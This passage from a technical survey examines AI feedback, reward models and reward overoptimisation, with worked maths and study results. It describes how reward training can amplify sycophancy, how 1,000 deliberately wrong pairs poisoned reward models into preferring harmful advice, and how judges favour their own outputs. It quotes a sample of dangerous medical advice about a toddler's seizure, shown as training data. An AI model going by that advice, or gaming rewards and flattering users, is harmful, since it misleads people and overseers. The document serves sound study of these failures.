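People still shaped much of this pipeline. The researchers chose the principles in a way they call fairly ad hoc and wrote worked examples for the judge. Human raters supplied all the helpfulness labels for both the starting model and the final reward model. Crowdworkers then judged the results.

They found the new models significantly more harmless than models trained on human harm labels, with little loss of helpfulness. The new models were also almost never evasive, while the earlier ones often gave stock refusals.

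Part of this advantage probably reflects a change in instructions. When Anthropic collected the human harm labels, it asked crowdworkers for the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasion. For the new evaluation, it told them to prefer responses that explained their objections. The researchers could write principles with this aim in mind, but they could not change the old labels. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether people or models are better judges of harm, but it does show how much easier it is to revise a principle than to collect new human labels.

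Too much reinforcement learning made the models harsh or led them to add stock reassurance. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea and then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." A judge may reasonably prefer the kinder of two answers, but training on that preference can lead a model to add reassurance by rote.

The written criticisms were also often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were usually less harmful, and large models did about as well without the criticism step. In an example about shoplifting, the model's fourth criticism was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned a child. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's stated reasons explain what it did.

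### Early comparisons with human feedback

Bai and colleagues had replaced only the harm labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared full AI feedback with full human feedback at Google. Their judge was a large version of the PaLM 2 model, and the policy was a much smaller one. Human evaluators compared the trained policies with each other and with a baseline that had no reinforcement learning:

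| Comparison | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against baseline | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF against baseline | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| RLAIF with a small judge against baseline | 68% | not tested |
| Small judge's scores used directly as reward, against baseline | 74% | 66% |

On a third task, evaluators rated 88 per cent of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, compared with 76 per cent for the RLHF model and 64 per cent for the baseline. This study and Bai and colleagues' both took their human harm labels from early Anthropic data, so their results are not independent evidence that people judge harm poorly.

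Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. An even win rate between a model trained on AI labels and one trained on human labels means only that evaluators liked the two equally overall. The models could still have had different faults, and the evaluators could have missed faults common to both.

In many open RLAIF pipelines, a weaker model wrote the example answers for fine-tuning and a stronger model then judged the responses. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) found that this mismatch explained nearly all of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Training only on example answers from the stronger model worked better than the existing RLAIF pipelines.

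That explanation fits less well when the judge is no larger than the policy. For helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used the same model as the judge and the starting policy, and people still preferred the trained version to the baseline 66 per cent of the time.

### How a model can learn from its own judgments

It is puzzling that a model can learn from its own labels. If it could already recognise a better answer, it is unclear why it didn't write one, and if it couldn't, its labels should have taught it nothing. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) suggests that a model's internal representations contain more information about human values than its ordinary writing uses. A direct question about harm draws on that information more strongly than next-word prediction does, because most pretraining text has little to do with ethics.

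*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) proposed measuring the gaps between a model's abilities to generate, judge and criticise answers. Young later added a mathematical model of how training could narrow such a gap.

A network represents a prompt and response internally as a list of numbers, $h(x,y)$, which we can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions. Young uses three directions in that space:

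- $v^{*}$ is the direction of true safety. A response's safety is $S(x,y) = \langle h(x,y), v^{*}\rangle + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the part that the representation does not capture.
- $w$ is the direction the model favours when it writes. Its log-probability for a response is $\langle h(x,y), w\rangle$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt.
- $v_c$ is the direction the model favours when it judges under constitution $c$. It prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\langle h(x,y_1)-h(x,y_2), v_c\rangle)$.

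The brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. It is positive when two arrows point in broadly the same direction.

The judge's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a score of $\langle h, v_c\rangle$. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, so training changes the writing direction from $w$ to $w + v_c/\tau$. For a small change, the gain in average safety is approximately

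$$\Delta S \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\,\langle \Sigma_w v_c,\, v^{*}\rangle$$

where $\Sigma_w$ describes how the representations vary across the model's current responses. Training helps at first if this inner product is positive. If the representations vary equally in every direction, $v_c$ and $v^{*}$ need only be less than 90 degrees apart.

Young's abstract requires the judging direction to match true values better than the writing direction does. The theorem's condition is weaker, because training adds the judging direction $v_c$ to the writing direction $w$ instead of replacing $w$, so even a judge with a weak positive link to safety can help.

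### A two-dimensional example and a ceiling

In Young's example, the first coordinate represents safety and the second represents everything else. The directions are $v^{*} = (1, 0)$, $w = (0.1, 0.995)$ and $v_c = (0.95, 0.31)$. With $\tau = 1$, training produces the direction $(1.05, 1.305)$. Its safety component is 0.63 after rescaling to length 1, up from 0.1 in $w$.

Suppose two responses differ by one unit of safety and are otherwise alike. Before training, the model favours the safer one by odds of $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1 to 1. Afterwards, the odds are $e^{1.05}$, or about 2.9 to 1.

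With a badly chosen constitution, self-judgment makes the model less safe. If $v_c$ is $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the trained direction is $(-0.7, 1.595)$, and the less safe response becomes about twice as likely as the safer one. The two were almost equally likely under the original model.

Even the best constitution cannot retrieve information that the representation lacks. Young defines encoding quality, $\rho$, as the correlation between true safety and the part of it that the representation captures. When choosing the better of two responses, a perfect judge gains $\sigma_S/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, or about 0.56 standard deviations of safety. A judge limited to the representation gains at most $\rho$ times as much, so it falls short by at least

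$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$ and two samples, the earlier best-of-$n$ formula gives a gain of 0.45 standard deviations. More labels from the same judge would not raise this ceiling, but a judge with better representations might. Young points to Lee and colleagues' finding that quality fell by 4 per cent when they replaced the large judge with a smaller one, and by another 11 per cent when they used the smallest. On this account, AI feedback should also do poorly on local customs and new moral problems that pretraining text rarely covers.

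### What the result depends on

The model's main assumption is that the constitution directs the judge towards true safety. To explain why judging should work better than writing, Young assumes that the constitution's direction, $v_c$, is almost perfectly aligned with the true safety direction, $v^{*}$. The model does not specify how the wording of a principle determines $v_c$, so it cannot be used to predict which constitutions will work. Young also reports no new experiments.

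The assumption that safety is a linear function of the representation matters less, because Young proves that a small training step still helps without it whenever the judge's score and true safety have a positive covariance across the model's current responses. Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy by nearly the same condition, and they found in experiments that optimising such a proxy further can do harm. Young's result therefore applies to the start of training, and the harsh, over-trained models in Bai and colleagues' study could have really improved at first.

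Young also identifies values that do not follow this pattern because the right amount lies somewhere in the middle. Formality and level of detail are examples, as is the caution in the software owner's case. A judge that favours caveats would improve an incautious model but make an overcautious one worse, so the same principle could help at one point in a training run and harm at another.

The claim that harmful constitutions exist also depends on the assumption that some prompt can activate the antisocial tendencies in pretraining text. Young's practical concern is that an innocently worded principle, such as one that favours "authenticity" or discourages preachiness, might favour harmful responses without anybody noticing. Yet Bai and colleagues rewrote some of their principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and thought the models behaved better as a result. A developer can't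 judge the effect of such wording just by reading it, and has to test it on a trained model.

### Position, length and self-preference

Even with suitable principles, a judge may favour a response for irrelevant reasons, such as the order of the options. Lee and colleagues found this position bias especially in smaller judges. To reduce it, they asked for each judgment twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results.

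Suppose a judge would prefer the pilot sentence by one point if order had no effect, but adds two points to whichever response comes first. It chooses the pilot sentence 95 per cent of the time when it comes first and 27 per cent of the time when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 61 per cent, which favours the right response but less strongly than the 73 per cent an unbiased judge would give.

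Reversing the order of the responses doesn't correct a bias toward length, because the longer response is still longer in either position. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, both AI and human feedback produced longer responses than the baseline, so the drift toward length isn't unique to AI judges. After the team corrected for length, both methods still beat the baseline on the main tasks, but neither showed a meaningful improvement on another dataset, from Stanford.

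Judges may also favour their own work. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. The models may have liked a familiar style or failed to see why the human work was better, and either fault would matter in a judge.

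If one model writes both responses in a pair, a fixed bonus for its own work cancels out. A preference for its usual style does not, because one of the two responses may be more typical than the other. Young's notation lets us calculate the effect. If the judging direction includes an extra $k$ times the writing direction, training produces

$$\left(1+\frac{k}{\tau}\right)w + \frac{1}{\tau}v_c$$

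With $k = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the weight on the original writing direction triples. A habit that originally made one phrasing twice as likely as another would make it eight times as likely. Self-preference therefore strengthens a habit from pretraining that the constitution never mentions.

Some methods deliberately use the judge's own answer. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) describes a method that made a 13-billion-parameter model useful as a judge under a principle as broad as "best for humanity". The model first answers the request itself, then uses that answer as a reference for criticising the candidates. Policies trained on its labels did significantly better on benchmarks. But if the judge answered the software owner with the blunt claim, it might then criticise the pilot sentence as a mistake.

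### When the judge and the student are related

Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a student model because the two are related. The student may have been trained on text the judge generated, or both may be built from the same earlier model. The judge then scores the student's responses too highly because they contain familiar patterns.

Even a half-point bonus raises the related model's chance of winning an evenly matched comparison from 50 to 62 per cent. If a developer collects candidate responses from several models, this bonus steers training towards models related to the judge. If the developer also uses that judge to evaluate the trained student, the same error makes the student appear better than it is.

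Developers can check for leakage by repeating some comparisons with a judge from another company. If the student's lead shrinks, leakage is a likely cause. If the lead stays the same, the judges may still share a bias, since models from different companies learn from much of the same public text.

### Judges that agree with each other

Mao's *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (August 2026) allows a direct comparison of how well language models agree with each other and with people. A non-expert, a professional annotation team and five models each labelled 90 research questions. For each question, they decided whether later astronomy papers had answered it, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or ignored it.

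| Raters | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Non-expert and professional team | 0.17 |
| Each model and the professional team | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Each model and the non-expert | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. A developer who compared a judge only with another leading model would have found more than three times the agreement that the two human raters reached.

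The two leading models may have agreed with each other partly because they had something in common besides accuracy, such as a similar reading of the categories. We can test this roughly by treating kappa as a correlation. If the two people and the two models had only the right answer in common, kappa between people and models should be about $\sqrt{0.17 \times 0.60}$, or 0.32. Both models fell below that: their kappa was 0.21 with the professionals and 0.02 with the non-expert. This suggests that accurate models and careless people don't fully explain the results, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only 90 questions and two human raters.

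Mao blames the categories more than the judges, since careful people could not apply them consistently either. That task also differs from applying a constitution. Still, the kappa of about 0.4 among judges applying the Model Spec likewise measures only how well the models agree with each other, not how well they agree with the people who wrote the spec.

High agreement among AI judges is not always desirable. When labels serve as what Coyne calls evidence about community standards, near-unanimity would be a warning sign if the community is divided.

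### Is AI feedback low in noise and high in bias?

AI judges repeat their own verdicts more consistently in some studies than in others. When Mao reran the same judge with an identical prompt, it repeated 97 per cent of its outcome labels in one run and 93 per cent in another. In Clifford and colleagues' study, models repeated their earlier verdicts on individual principles only about 81 per cent of the time. The Manning textbook's rule of thumb, that human preferences are noisy but relatively unbiased while synthetic data is less noisy but more biased, is therefore only partly right.

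Changing the form of the question has a larger effect. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that scores for two responses conflicted with a direct ranking of them in 60 per cent of comparisons, whether the judges were people or AI. In Mao's study, labels from an equivalent rewrite of the prompt agreed with the original labels at a kappa of only 0.68. Replacing the category names with neutral codes, while keeping their definitions word for word, reduced kappa to 0.57. The judge evidently relied partly on the connotations of the names.

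This sensitivity biases the labels if a developer uses one prompt for all of them. Varying the wording turns some of that bias into noise that averages out. This may be why Bai and colleagues found that drawing from 16 principles made their reward model more robust than using one throughout. Variation cannot remove a bias that appears under every wording, such as a general preference for long answers.

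Leniency that raises every score equally cancels out when an AI judge compares two responses, but not when it uses a rubric to decide whether a single response passes. In one example of leniency, Mao gave a judge evidence for a different question. The judge still reported in 20 per cent of cases that later research had engaged with the original question, compared with 74 per cent when it had the right evidence.

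The rule also overestimates human raters, who can share biases too. Combining human and AI labels can use the strengths of both. Liu and colleagues describe work from 2026 that combines many biased AI labels with a few human ones. In a simple version, suppose an AI judge prefers the blunter response in 70 per cent of 100,000 pairs. In a random sample of 1,000 of these pairs, the judge again prefers the blunter response 70 per cent of the time, but people prefer it only 55 per cent of the time. The developer can then lower the estimate of how often people would prefer the blunter response across all the pairs by 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about two points.

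This corrects the average without identifying which individual labels are wrong. To find those, the developer would need to know which kinds of prompt or response the judge mislabels, and a sample of 1,000 may contain few examples of each. The correction also moves the average toward what those particular people would have chosen, including any shared preference for flattery.

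## What reward models add to the judgments they learn from

To score responses that nobody compared, a reward model relies on what it learned earlier as a language model.

Most reward models start as a chatbot. Developers replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score:

$$r(x,y) = w^{\top} h(x,y)$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the model's internal representation of the prompt and response, and $w$ is the new layer's list of weights. Training adjusts both. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in score.

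The same labels can fit several rules, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a larger sample does not remove the ambiguity. Which rule a reward model learns probably depends on how the starting model represents the responses.

A reward model also inherits abilities from its starting model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models trained from several starting models on the same collections of preference data. On mathematics, those built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat those built on Llama models with 70 billion. The Qwen model was already good at mathematics, and the reward models built on it kept this skill.

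### Love and freedom

Reward models also take on values from the pretrained models they are built on. On a prompt for "the greatest thing ever" in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama favoured variants of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how general this difference is.

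The researchers had ten leading open reward models, all based on Gemma or Llama, score every token in their vocabularies as a complete answer to 54 prompts. A token is a word or part of a word. Half the prompts were about the best of something and half about the worst. The researchers then compared the ranks of 263 words from a list that psychologists had validated. Some were agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which relate to individual goals. The others were communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which relate to bonds with other people.

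For positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for negative prompts, so word familiarity alone does not explain the rankings. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. They also appeared among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most in training. On average, the Gemma-based models' top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 and 2.3.

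To find the source, the team looked at the probabilities that two of the starting models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 nouns from the list. The same split appeared in the instruction-tuned versions and in the purely pretrained versions, which had received no feedback.

A second test used the mathematics of direct preference optimisation, which treats the log ratio of two models' probabilities as a reward. The team calculated the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, giving little weight to tokens that neither model would produce. For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest of some 85,000 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

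The team also trained its own reward models from the two small starting models, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the models narrowed early on but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Experiments with a second dataset suggested that mitigating the difference takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. However, reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the others after 100,000 pairs, and another team's Gemma and Llama reward models kept a striking gap after more than 630,000. That team's method deliberately preserved the starting model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values as well.

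One-word answers are a narrow test, and the controlled runs used only small models. But each pair of models learned from the same labels, so the difference in their scores cannot come from the labels. A developer who checked the principles, the guidelines and the judgments would not find this divergence, because it was in none of them. If the policy and the reward model start from the same base model, the KL penalty also helps preserve that model's leaning in the policy, so both err in the same direction.

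### A thousand harmful pairs

Labels on one subject can also change how a reward model behaves on unrelated subjects. Training a language model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) tested whether this also happens to reward models.

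They started with two strong open reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, that their developer had trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. They trained each further on 1,000 pairs of answers to either medical or financial questions. Each pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice of similar length and caution, and the label always favoured the harmful answer. In one example, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure, which came with a fever. The answer labelled better says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department, while the other says that a medical professional must see the child that day.

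Puri and Prakash then tested the models on 799 new pairs covering eight areas, including law, sport and home safety. A different language model wrote these pairs, so the reward models could not do well just by recognising the first writer's style. Before the extra training, the Llama-based reward model never scored the harmful answer higher. Afterwards, it usually did. Language models trained on the same pairs changed much less:

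| Starting model and training topic | Language model before | After imitating harmful answers | After direct preference training | Reward model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |

(The paper also gives 95.5 per cent for the Llama-based reward model with financial training, but its results for the eight areas average 97.6.)

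The comparison is imperfect because a language model does not score answers. Puri and Prakash instead counted how often it assigned the harmful answer a higher probability, which is different from judging it better. But language models trained directly on the pairs gave no misaligned answers in 800 responses to open-ended questions, and those trained to imitate the harmful answers gave misaligned ones only 1.2 to 8 per cent of the time.

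The preference for harmful answers was weaker on some topics. After medical training, the Llama-based reward model preferred the harmful answer in every pair about home safety but in only 55 per cent of pairs about relationships. On broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, it preferred the harmful answer in 17 per cent of pairs after medical training and 37 per cent after financial training.

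The model's internal representations help explain why so few pairs were enough. In the original Llama-based reward model, the representations of sound and harmful answers were 27.6 degrees apart. Training reduced the angle to about 3.5 degrees, and a further small rotation was enough to put harmful answers on the higher-scoring side. A control model, trained to prefer the politer of two equally sound medical answers, showed nearly the same compression. It still preferred the sound answer in about 90 per cent of the test pairs, though the sound answer's average lead shrank from 37 points to 3. Puri and Prakash have not established that the compression is necessary for the reversal.

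In this experiment, all 1,000 labels in the final round of training were wrong. That is closer to sabotage, or to one badly faulty batch of data, than to ordinary mistakes by raters. Puri and Prakash also did not train a policy against the altered reward models. Even so, the reward model compounded the divergence, because wrong labels about one subject led it to make errors about eight.

### What a single score leaves out

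A reward model also loses information that the labels contain. If raters want different things, it has to combine their preferences into one ranking. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) restates a 2023 theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is each response's average chance of beating the alternatives.

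This can override the majority's preference. Suppose the candidates for the software owner's website are the pilot sentence, the blunt claim and an exaggerated version that guarantees savings of at least 30 per cent. Sixty per cent of raters rank them in that order. The other 40 per cent put the blunt claim first, the exaggerated version second and the pilot sentence last.

The pilot sentence beats each rival 60 per cent of the time. The blunt claim beats the pilot sentence 40 per cent of the time and the exaggerated version every time, so it wins 70 per cent of its comparisons on average. If raters compare all the pairs equally often, the fitted reward model scores the blunt claim about 0.3 points above the pilot sentence, although most raters prefer the pilot sentence. No rater puts the exaggerated version first, but without it in the data, the pilot sentence would lead by 0.4 points.

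Pooling can also favour a response that harms a minority, or produce a rule that no group of raters holds, as *AllotNet* (2026) warns in discussing decisions about humanitarian aid. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, has the same problem, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Pooling does preserve the order of two responses when all the raters agree on it, as they do for the blunt and exaggerated claims here.

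Choosing a single winner also hides agreement that several responses are good enough. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) found that for 79.4 per cent of 107 prompts, at least two of each prompt's three raters accepted more than one response. Counting only the winners could reverse the order of the responses, because a response that many people accept may rarely be anyone's favourite.

Because labels don't include reasons, a reward model can also learn to pick the right response for the wrong reason. Some newer reward models write a justification before they choose, which lets researchers check for this. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The reward model correctly preferred a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but justified its choice by citing the bulleted list.

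Two of the reward models that Lai and colleagues tested were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the first gave unsound reasons for 59 per cent of its correct choices, and the second for 40 per cent. A policy trained with the first got much worse, while one trained with the second kept improving. Lai and colleagues then trained reward models by rewarding them only when both the choice and the reason were right. For the larger of two models, the rate of unsound reasons on the same benchmark was 29 per cent, compared with 47 per cent when only the choice was rewarded, and accuracy was similar.

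Those rates depend heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other reasons matched them. It also had the lowest rate of unsound reasons. In addition, a written justification may not be what produced the choice.

### Length, confidence and agreement

When a surface feature often accompanies good answers, a reward model may reward the feature instead of the quality. Length is the best-known example, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also studies a bias linked to the number of paragraphs. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models for several such biases.

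In the test for length, a language model padded correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to 480. An older reward model chose correct answers over wrong ones more often when the correct ones were padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose the correct answers less often when they were padded, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

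All five reward models scored a confident wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. A note warning the software owner about the small sample could also be scored lower, even when the caution is justified.

The reward models also tended to agree with users. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model otherwise got right, the model favoured the wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Three of the five models came from the same training pipeline but had different starting models, and their rates were 24, 31 and 43 per cent. Labels may have introduced this bias, but the starting model apparently affects its strength.

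Some of these habits are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's average representations of long and short answers to find a direction associated with length, then removed the component along that direction before scoring. This worked for length and hedging with little loss of accuracy. It failed for agreement, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems.

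Removing one bias can also strengthen another. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to a reward, the trained policy's responses shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but they expressed more confidence, and accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Confidence and accuracy did not change in training without the penalty. Penalising length discourages hedging, and reward models already give higher scores to confident answers.

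### When averaging wins

Fitting one model to many labels also has an advantage, because unrelated mistakes cancel out. Suppose raters should always choose the more accurate of two otherwise similar responses but choose the wrong one 30 per cent of the time. With 100 such comparisons, the measured preference has a standard error of less than 5 percentage points, so a reward model can almost certainly learn that accuracy is better. With four comparisons, there is a 35 per cent chance that the labels are tied or favour the less accurate responses, and the starting model's existing bias may then determine which preference the reward model learns.

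The labels' effect on a particular question therefore depends on how many of them bear on it, so the total can be misleading. As a rough illustration, suppose the starting model's preference for freedom over love carries as much weight as 100 relevant comparisons, and only one preference pair in 1,000 is relevant. The labels would then have 44 per cent of the influence after 77,000 pairs and 91 per cent after a million. This difference in relevance may be why ordinary preference data changes the ranking of love and freedom so slowly, while 1,000 pairs that all favour harmful advice can reverse a preference for safe advice.

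Collecting more labels does not remove a habit that raters share, such as choosing familiar formats. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the Bradley-Terry model can represent such a habit perfectly, so the reward model's scores reflect it.

A reward model mainly averages out raters' mistakes when the raters want the same thing, make unrelated mistakes and have compared many similar responses. On rarely covered subjects, the starting model's leanings are likely to affect the reward model's scores more than the labels do. When raters have conflicting aims, more data makes the pooled ranking more precise but doesn't resolve the conflict.

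### What benchmarks can detect

Developers usually test a reward model by checking whether it ranks good responses above bad ones. RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025, has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. The best model at the time scored 84.1 per cent overall, but 66.3 per cent on following precise instructions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* entry covers 188 test subjects and does not classify the benchmark as saturated.

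These scores predict well how a reward model will do at picking from a fixed set of responses. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on best-of-16 sampling. The scores are much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. In 17 training runs, reward models that scored from 50 to 69 per cent produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all, because they and the policy had different starting models.

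Other comparisons found similar results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model with 7 billion parameters pushed the policy towards longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept length much more stable. It also reports that a higher benchmark score did not necessarily mean a better policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between reward model accuracy and policy improvement was less than 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

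Part of the reason is that ordinary accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Shang and colleagues show that a reward model can often confuse two poor responses without doing harm, because training makes both less likely anyway. Accuracy predicted results somewhat better when they stopped counting such mistakes.

Benchmarks also need items with agreed answers, so they reveal little about values on which people differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests individual preferences instead. Its rankings correlated at 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks.

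A reward model's benchmark score may barely change even when its values are seriously reversed. Puri and Prakash's harmful training reduced the Llama-based reward model's RewardBench 2 score only from 83.8 to about 79 per cent, still above the unaltered Qwen-based model. The ten reward models that differed over love and freedom were all among the top scorers on the original RewardBench. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far one answer outscores another, so it would be the same whether the safe answer led by 37 points or by 3, although the difference matters to a policy trained on the scores.

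Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no benchmark based on a fixed set of responses can always show whether a repair has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the benchmark includes the true reward. In their proof, the same repaired reward model gets the same test results in four cases but has different effects on policies with different starting points. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias. To get that evidence, a developer would have to use the reward model to select responses or train a policy, both before and after the repair, and measure the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting responses.

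## Training the policy against the reward

Each earlier stage of the pipeline is meant to copy the one before it. Raters try to follow the guidelines, and the reward model is trained to reproduce the raters' choices, so an error matters only as often as it comes up. Reinforcement learning instead searches for responses that the reward model scores highly. A response that the reward model overrates may be rare at first, but whenever the policy produces one, training makes it more likely.

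### When training spreads a trait

Shapira and colleagues work out exactly when this happens. Take a trait that each response either has or lacks, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. If a share $p$ of the reference model's responses to a prompt have the trait, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective produces it with a share $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

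Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over the reference model's responses with the trait, and $m_0$ is the same average over those without it. Training makes the trait more common if $m_1 > m_0$ and less common if $m_1 < m_0$. If the reference model almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has little of that behavior to amplify.

Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones, and they count for more as the penalty weight $\tau$ falls. Suppose 20 per cent of the reference model's responses agree with a false belief, and every correction scores 0. Of the agreeing responses, 90 per cent score −0.5 and the other 10 per cent, which are charming, score 2. On average, agreement then scores 0.25 less than correction.

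| Penalty weight $\tau$ | Share of responses that agree |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 59% |

The same reward model slightly reduces sycophancy under light training but amplifies it under heavy training. A developer who compared only the average scores would have expected improvement throughout.

### The 2022 curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the OpenAI team replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a language model's responses against each of them. Because the gold model could score any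 response, the team could track the "true" reward throughout optimisation.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the improvement reverses. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

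Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, which for best-of-$n$ sampling is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, where the gold score has risen by 1 standard deviation. The KL divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the developer reaches the peak with about 147 samples. The gain shrinks to 0.66 standard deviations with 60,000 samples and to zero with about 24 million.

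For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d \approx 7.4$, where the KL divergence is about 55 and the gain is 1.48. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise it. A KL divergence that is safe for reinforcement learning may therefore be far too large for best-of-$n$.

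Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed in reinforcement learning. In the example, cutting $\beta$ by a tenth raises the peak gain by about a quarter, to 1.86, and nearly doubles the KL divergence at which the peak occurs. A modest fix to the reward model can therefore improve the trained policy more than a comparison of reward models would suggest.

Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from unfamiliar responses. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where length helps. Ordinary noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but under their assumptions it would not make the gold score fall.

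In this setup, the gold model's scores are correct by definition. The experiment has no written principles, guidelines or human raters, so it measures only the divergence that enters after the labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between labels and human intent is another source of overoptimisation, which they did not measure. If a gold model rewarded blunt claims as the raters did, the software owner could get worse advertising copy while the gold score kept rising.

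### How much optimisation the data can support

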